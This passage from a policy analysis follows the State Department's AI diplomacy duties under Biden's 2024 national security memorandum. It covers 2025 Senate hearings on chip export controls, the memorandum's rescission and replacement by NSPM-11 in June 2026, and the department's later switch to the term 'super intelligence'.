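Rep. Don Beyer, a member of the House task force on AI, praised the memorandum in his office's *Beyer Statement on President Biden's National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but added that the executive branch's powers are limited and that Congress had to pass laws of its own. He wanted legal standards on bias, risk management and consumer protection. He also promoted the CREATE AI Act, a bill he had co-sponsored to give researchers shared computing resources, which the memorandum supported. His proposals partly overlapped with the Framework but did not cover State's diplomacy.

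### From norms to chips

On 2 December 2025 the Committee's subcommittee on East Asia, the Pacific and international cybersecurity held a hearing on AI competition with China. Ricketts chaired it, and Chris Coons was the senior Democrat. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) lists four witnesses, all from outside government: Gregory Allen of CSIS, Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic, Chris Miller of Tufts University and James Mulvenon of the consultancy Pamir.

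The hearing was mainly about hardware, although norms for AI had been due from State nine months earlier. Senator Chris Coons called advanced chips America's "sole competitive critical advantage in AI". He cited an official estimate that China could make 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, against more than 10 million from American and allied companies, in remarks his office published as *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*. All four witnesses opposed selling China two advanced Nvidia chips, the H200 and the Blackwell, according to IANS's *US sees India as key AI partner amid growing China challenge*.

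Allen (2025) made the best-developed argument for controls in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Critics say the controls push China to build its own industry and deprive American firms of revenue for research. Allen agreed that the controls had strengthened China's desire for self-reliance, but he doubted that selling more would weaken it. He noted that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment used to make them, though he acknowledged that this did not prove controls would have worked there. He also noted that one Chinese chipmaker had more than 800 people working to replace American technology in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. He concluded that China would pursue independence in any case, so the United States should make that as expensive as possible, above all by restricting chipmaking machines.

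Chris Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, named electricity and talent as the other two requirements for leadership. China was well ahead on electricity. He reported that about 40 percent of top AI researchers of Chinese origin worked in the United States in 2023, but that more were now staying in China. He thought attracting skilled people was the easiest way for Congress to help. The memorandum had given State a continuing duty to do this, though Miller did not mention it.

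The witnesses differed on smuggling, which could weaken controls on chip sales. According to IANS, Mulvenon said Beijing was confident of getting Western chips through smuggling and espionage on a "planetary scale". Miller expected smuggling to continue but saw no evidence that it was large enough to affect the strategic balance.

Only one of the proposals resembled the norms strategy. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) asked the administration to develop voluntary standards for "trusted AI" with friendly countries. The first standards could be for developers to test their models before release and publish the results. IANS reported that he saw the international AI summits, including one due in India in February 2026, as the best available place to negotiate them.

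Chhabra's standards had a more competitive purpose than Biden's norms. They would build agreement on the risks of Chinese models, and he expected them to make allied countries prefer American ones. Anthropic sells such models, so it stood to gain. The standards were the last of his four proposals, after tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment, and remote access to computing power and AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* identified him as a former Biden official, yet he told the senators that Biden had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect the American lead.

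Neither the written testimony of Allen, Chhabra and Miller nor Coons's opening remarks mention the memorandum or the norms strategy. None of the witnesses worked for State, so none of them could have told the senators whether the department had finished the strategy.

Rubio appeared before the full Committee on 2 June 2026, three days before Trump rescinded the memorandum. Ricketts asked him about AI but concentrated on chip-making equipment. He argued that allied governments had imposed weaker export controls than the United States, which let foreign companies sell China what American companies could not. Rubio agreed that controls mattered most for the most advanced technology. He promoted Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the AI supply chain, which he said had 13 or 14 members, including the United States.

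Rubio then briefly raised norms himself. He told Ricketts that the United States wanted to lead in "the standards that will govern how AI is used" as well as in the technology, and that job losses caused by AI could destabilize societies. Ricketts returned to export controls. John Barrasso, another Republican, praised Sweden for joining Pax Silica, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen accused Trump of lifting restrictions on sales of sophisticated chips to China. None of the three asked about the norms strategy, which had been due more than 15 months earlier.

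The Committee's attention shifted towards chips, but less sharply than a comparison of the hearings suggests. The 2023 hearing was about diplomacy and had State's own officials as witnesses, whereas the later two were about China and the budget. Fick was already recommending chip controls in 2023, and members of both parties already doubted that norms would affect China. Controls also suited Congress better than norms, because Congress can forbid a sale by law but cannot make another government accept a norm.

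### Bills and the case for a law

In December 2025 Coons announced that he and Ricketts would introduce the SAFE Chips Act, which would write the existing limits on AI chip sales to China into law for 30 months, according to MeriTalk. By June 2026 Ricketts had introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act with Risch and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. In *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026), Ricketts' office said the bill aimed to keep adversaries from buying chip-making equipment they cannot build themselves from the United States or its partners.

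Ricketts told Rubio that the MATCH Act would give State more leverage in negotiations with allies over their export controls. If the talks failed, the law would block foreign companies from selling the restricted technology anyway. That would give American diplomats a threat to use, which the memorandum did not give them for promoting norms. The bill would have State negotiate about exports, but it would not replace the norms strategy or the Framework's rules on the department's own use of AI.

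The main argument for putting such rules into law is permanence, since Trump would have needed Congress to undo a statute. At the budget hearing, Shaheen made a related point about foreign policy in general, saying that allies need to know American commitments will last and that this requires Congress to be involved. Her point applies fairly strongly to norms, because a government that adopts an American standard takes a risk if the next president may abandon it. A law could also have required State to send its strategy and yearly reports to the Committee.

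The argument for leaving the rules to the president is partly about speed. Fick complained that technology had overtaken the European AI Act before it passed, and Congress could easily make the same mistake. A president can revise a directive in weeks. The president also negotiates with other governments, and a law that fixed the American position in advance would leave diplomats less room to bargain. The 30-month limit in the SAFE Chips Act is one way to reduce the risk of outdated rules, because it would force Congress to revisit them.

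A law also does not guarantee that State will act. Ricketts had co-sponsored the bill to create a foundation, and at the June 2026 hearing he complained that the department had not launched it after more than a year and a half, according to Rev's record. A narrow law on AI diplomacy could have let State decide the content of the norms strategy and required only that it give the Committee a copy by a fixed date. State might have missed that date too, but the senators would have known the strategy was late.

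## What became of the tasks after January 2025

Trump left the memorandum formally in force for 501 days after his inauguration. All but one of the State Department's tasks with deadlines fell due in that period. During the same period, he also put the memorandum under review, reorganized the department and gave American diplomats different aims.

### The memorandum's standing until June 2026

On 20 January 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14148* revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110, but not the memorandum. Trump told the National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind. State's norms strategy was due on 21 February, during that review. The memorandum also required State to send yearly reports to the President through the National Security Advisor, who was now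 deciding whether to recommend rescinding it.

Three days later, Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It told his advisers to review everything the government had done under Executive Order 14110 and look for conflicts with his policy of "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any conflicting agency actions, where appropriate and lawful. The review arguably covered the memorandum, because Executive Order 14110 had called for it. State could have used the new order to halt its own guidance on AI, but not to cancel its duty to write that guidance, because a department cannot rescind a president's directive.

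Outsiders treated the memorandum as still in force but at risk. In an April 2025 Just Security podcast, *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, the host Brianna Rosen said it was still in place. Her guest Joshua Geltzer, formerly legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, presumed that it was under review and described national security AI policy as being in "wait and see mode". The best evidence that it remained in force is that the White House rescinded it by number in June 2026, which would have been pointless if an earlier order had already ended it.

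The Framework's minimum practices for high-impact AI took effect on 22 April 2025 and formally bound agencies for 409 days, all under Trump. It is unclear whether agencies followed them, since an informal order to stop, of the kind Shaw described, need not leave any public trace.

### How the January 2025 forecast held up

Shaw had expected the memorandum's provisions on bias and discrimination to be dropped first, and its work on foreign threats, energy and computing to continue or grow. He thought voluntary safety testing might survive because it put no duties on companies. He was unsure about skilled immigration.

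Shaw was mostly right about the direction of policy. NSPM-11 forbids "ideological bias" but does not mention discrimination. It also includes work on computing facilities, hiring and foreign AI. In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites for possible data centers and dropped Biden's emphasis on clean power, according to Geltzer, much as Shaw had predicted. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept safety testing, calling for the government to evaluate advanced models for security risks in partnership with their developers.

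How Trump would change the memorandum was harder to predict. Shaw had described the provisions on bias as easy to remove separately, but Trump did not publicly amend the memorandum before replacing all of it. Shaw had allowed for this, noting that the new administration might find a full repeal more convenient than removing individual provisions. His five topics did not include the norms strategy, which was State's largest task, so his forecast is little help there.

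### Unfinished, or finished and unpublished

It is unclear whether State completed any of the tasks that fell due after the inauguration. For most of them, the lack of a public record is weak evidence either way, because State could have done its part without publishing anything.

State could have kept the norms strategy itself secret, but it could not have promoted norms without telling other governments about them. If the strategy was in use, it should therefore have affected what American officials said in public. Three official texts dealt with similar subjects in 2025 and 2026: the international part of the Action Plan, Senate testimony by a State Department under secretary, and NSPM-11. None refers to the norms strategy. In the Action Plan and NSPM-11, the White House asked State for new strategies with different aims.

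This is fairly good evidence that the norms strategy was not guiding American diplomacy by mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence that State never wrote it, because the new leadership could have shelved a finished draft.

State's first report was due on 21 July 2025. Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second was due a year later, so a reporting duty that Biden meant to last at least five years came due only once. The coordination group's joint report also came due only once, in October 2025.

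More evidence is available on visas. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, told the Committee that State had strengthened and sped up its visa vetting to protect sensitive American technology. He said that denials on these grounds more than doubled in 2025, mainly for Chinese nationals (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). Faster vetting was one of the memorandum's aims, and more denials do not necessarily conflict with it, since Biden also wanted "appropriate vetting". But the task was meant to attract AI specialists, and DiNanno gave no figures for those State had helped to bring in.

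### A reorganized department

State had to coordinate with USAID, among others, on the norms strategy. The administration began dismantling USAID within weeks of the inauguration, before the strategy was due, and the agency stopped running foreign aid programmes on 1 July 2025. State took over what remained. Biden had wanted American diplomacy to promote "equitable access to AI's benefits", and USAID had more experience of delivering aid to poorer countries than the other agencies State had to coordinate with.

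State reorganized its own security offices the same month. According to DiNanno, his part of the department grew from three bureaus to five. State merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, moved in the bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement, and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats. The new bureau works on hostile uses of technology in cyberspace, in outer space and under the sea, and on malicious uses of AI and quantum computing. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which Fick had led under Biden, still existed in March 2026 and shared the cybersecurity work.

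The Bureau of Emerging Threats leads State's response to AI-related threats to national security. DiNanno said this included "promoting American AI security as the international gold standard" and imposing consequences on adversaries for malicious use of AI. The first is still a kind of norm-setting, but it concerns the security of AI systems, whereas Biden's norms also covered human rights, privacy and a government's own conduct.

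DiNanno's general view of agreements also gives little support to a voluntary code such as the Political Declaration on military AI. He told the senators that arms control without verification and enforcement was only "the illusion of security". That remark was not about AI, and his statement never mentions the Declaration, but the Declaration would not meet his standard because it provides for neither verification nor enforcement.

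### State's new diplomatic aims

The White House set out its replacement for Biden's AI diplomacy on 23 July 2025. The international part of the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policies, gave State four main jobs:

- help the Commerce Department close deals to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications;
- argue in international bodies for rules that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence;
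- work with Commerce on measures to keep sensitive technology and research from adversaries;
- lead a "technology diplomacy strategic plan" to persuade allies to adopt export controls that complement American ones.

The last job most resembles the norms strategy, since State again had to lead several departments in writing a plan to influence other governments. But the new plan was about what allies sell to adversaries. If allies supplied technology that the United States was withholding, the White House suggested using tariffs and a rule that extends American export controls to some foreign-made products. The norms strategy had no such penalties behind it, but it had a deadline, while the Action Plan set none for these four jobs.

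The White House also criticized some of the international work that the earlier strategy relied on. It complained that too many international efforts on AI had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas at odds with American values. Its list of bodies working on AI rules began with the United Nations, the OECD and the G7. Biden had told State to build on texts from all three, and the G7 text was a code of conduct. But the White House did not call for leaving these bodies. It supported cooperation among like-minded countries and wanted American diplomats to argue "vigorously" inside them.

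American officials had already shown the change in public. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, ten days before the norms strategy was due, the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralized international control of AI. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), dated November and released in December, extended the argument beyond AI. It criticized earlier leaders for having "lashed American policy to a network of international institutions", some of which it described as hostile to the United States or to national sovereignty.

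The administration made at least one proposal to use AI within a multilateral treaty. DiNanno said State was trying to carry out Trump's idea for an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and hoped to do so "in the very near term". The system would help enforce the convention's existing ban on biological weapons without creating a rule about AI.

The status of the Political Declaration is less clear. Biden's instruction that State advance its measures ended in June 2026, but ending an internal order does not withdraw an endorsement the United States made to other governments. NSPM-11 does not renounce the Declaration or contain any instruction to promote it. On paper, the United States still endorses the Declaration it launched, but State no longer has a public presidential instruction to recruit more countries or help them apply it.

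### NSPM-11 and the new strategy

On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded the memorandum along with "associated guidance". That phrase most naturally includes the Framework, which Biden had ordered specifically to carry out part of the memorandum, and probably also any guidance that State wrote to apply the Framework.

Trump then gave State one diplomatic task, which was to write a strategy for engaging allies and partners to address foreign AI that threatens American security, the economy or "strategic competitiveness". The Director of National Intelligence has to prioritize collecting and analysing intelligence on those threats, and State's strategy has to cover sharing the findings with allies and partners as appropriate.

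| | Norms strategy (October 2024) | New strategy (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Spread shared norms for safe AI and its responsible use in national security | Counter threats from foreign AI and foreign AI policies |
| American partners | Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, the US Mission to the UN and USAID | Director of National Intelligence |
| Foreign partners | Allies and partners, plus work through the UN, the G7 and technical organizations | Allies and partners |
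| Deadline | 120 days | None |
| Competitors | State had to include guidance on engaging them | Possible subjects of intelligence collection, with no instruction to engage them |
| Reporting | Yearly report to the President on all of State's tasks | None in the public text |

The intelligence task covers foreign "AI governance and policies" as well as technology, and the text does not limit it to adversaries. Under a literal reading, a European law that hurt American AI companies could count as a threat to competitiveness. Biden had treated foreign rules mainly as something State should help shape. State would find it awkward to share findings about such a law with the governments that had passed it. Chinese models and standards are the more likely targets.

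Trump set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for four of the six groups of tasks in the same part of NSPM-11, but none for State's strategy or an Energy Department programme. State also has to wait for intelligence findings before it can share them, and the Director of National Intelligence has no deadline either.

NSPM-11 omits several of State's other tasks. It contains nothing on visas and includes no request for a study of developing AI jointly with allies. Work on hiring and training continues in a different form. Agencies are using special pay powers, and the Pentagon and the intelligence director are writing a common AI curriculum.

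NSPM-11 did give State a duty concerning its suppliers. Agencies with national security systems must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. Part of that policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that Americans depend on for their missions. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. This waiver lets an agency keep a supplier, whereas a waiver under the Framework excused an agency from a safeguard on its own use of AI.

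Foreign governments have a similar worry about American suppliers. In July 2026 Rubio sent diplomats around the world talking points and told them to rebut claims of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*. The newspaper linked the fears to the administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. State therefore had to reassure other countries about this risk while Trump was using contracts to remove it for the United States.

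### Continuity or removal

Michael Horowitz, who had defended Biden's norms in 2024, found "more continuity than change" in policy for national security agencies in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen. His main evidence was that both presidents made human commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. He also thought an update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons was sensible and already expected. But he questioned whether anyone would trust Trump's White House to carry out a policy of accountability.

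EPIC considered NSPM-11 a removal of safeguards because it contains no list of prohibited uses and no minimum practices. EPIC also objected to wording about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. This objection is directly relevant to State because officials planned in 2025 to use AI to review the social media posts of student visa holders, who were noncitizens living in the country.

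In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association interpreted NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach than Trump had taken in 2025.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different comparisons. Horowitz was mainly discussing military command, and Klare was comparing Trump with his own first year. On the rules for State's own tools, EPIC's reading is more convincing, at least as things stood on 5 June. The invented visa tool from earlier, for example, scored applicants on a classified system. Before that date, the Framework barred it from making the final decision and required State to test it. Afterwards neither rule applied, and OMB's ordinary rules did not cover the tool because they exclude national security systems. Other laws still applied,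 as did Trump's general ban on using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but neither required State to test the tool.

The view that Trump's policy continues Biden's fits State's diplomacy least well. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official and Horowitz's co-author, noted that Biden's approach had "pressed for shared international norms", while Trump's relies on the government's own testing and on contract terms. Cooperation with allies continues, but it now aims to counter threats, and State no longer has to seek wider agreement on how governments should use AI.

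### The replacement rules and "super intelligence"

How much EPIC's criticism still applies depends on a policy that Trump ordered at the same time. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a government body that sets security rules for those systems, had until 3 September 2026 to issue new rules on AI use. The rules had to include reporting requirements and match OMB's M-25-21 as far as appropriate. M-25-21 kept minimum practices for high-impact AI, so rules that followed it closely would restore much of what the Framework had required, though perhaps not the bans.

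A classified annex was due on the same day. It is unclear whether either document appeared on time, and the government might not announce a classified one. State has to update its guidance once the new rules exist, and then review it every year. Its strategy for allies has no deadline.

In September 2026 the State Department told diplomats in its international organizations bureau to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", ABC News reported (*US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*, 2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman reported that an October cable extended the rule to emails, speeches, websites and official titles across the department, with exceptions for legal language and historical records (*State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). Anyone following State's work, including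 the new strategy, therefore has to search for both terms.

State's new usage also blurs a useful distinction, because specialists normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. In October Rubio announced a high-level task force on the American approach to superintelligence and acknowledged that the technology posed serious risks, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). Under the new usage, the task force could be concerned with the most extreme future systems or with AI in general.
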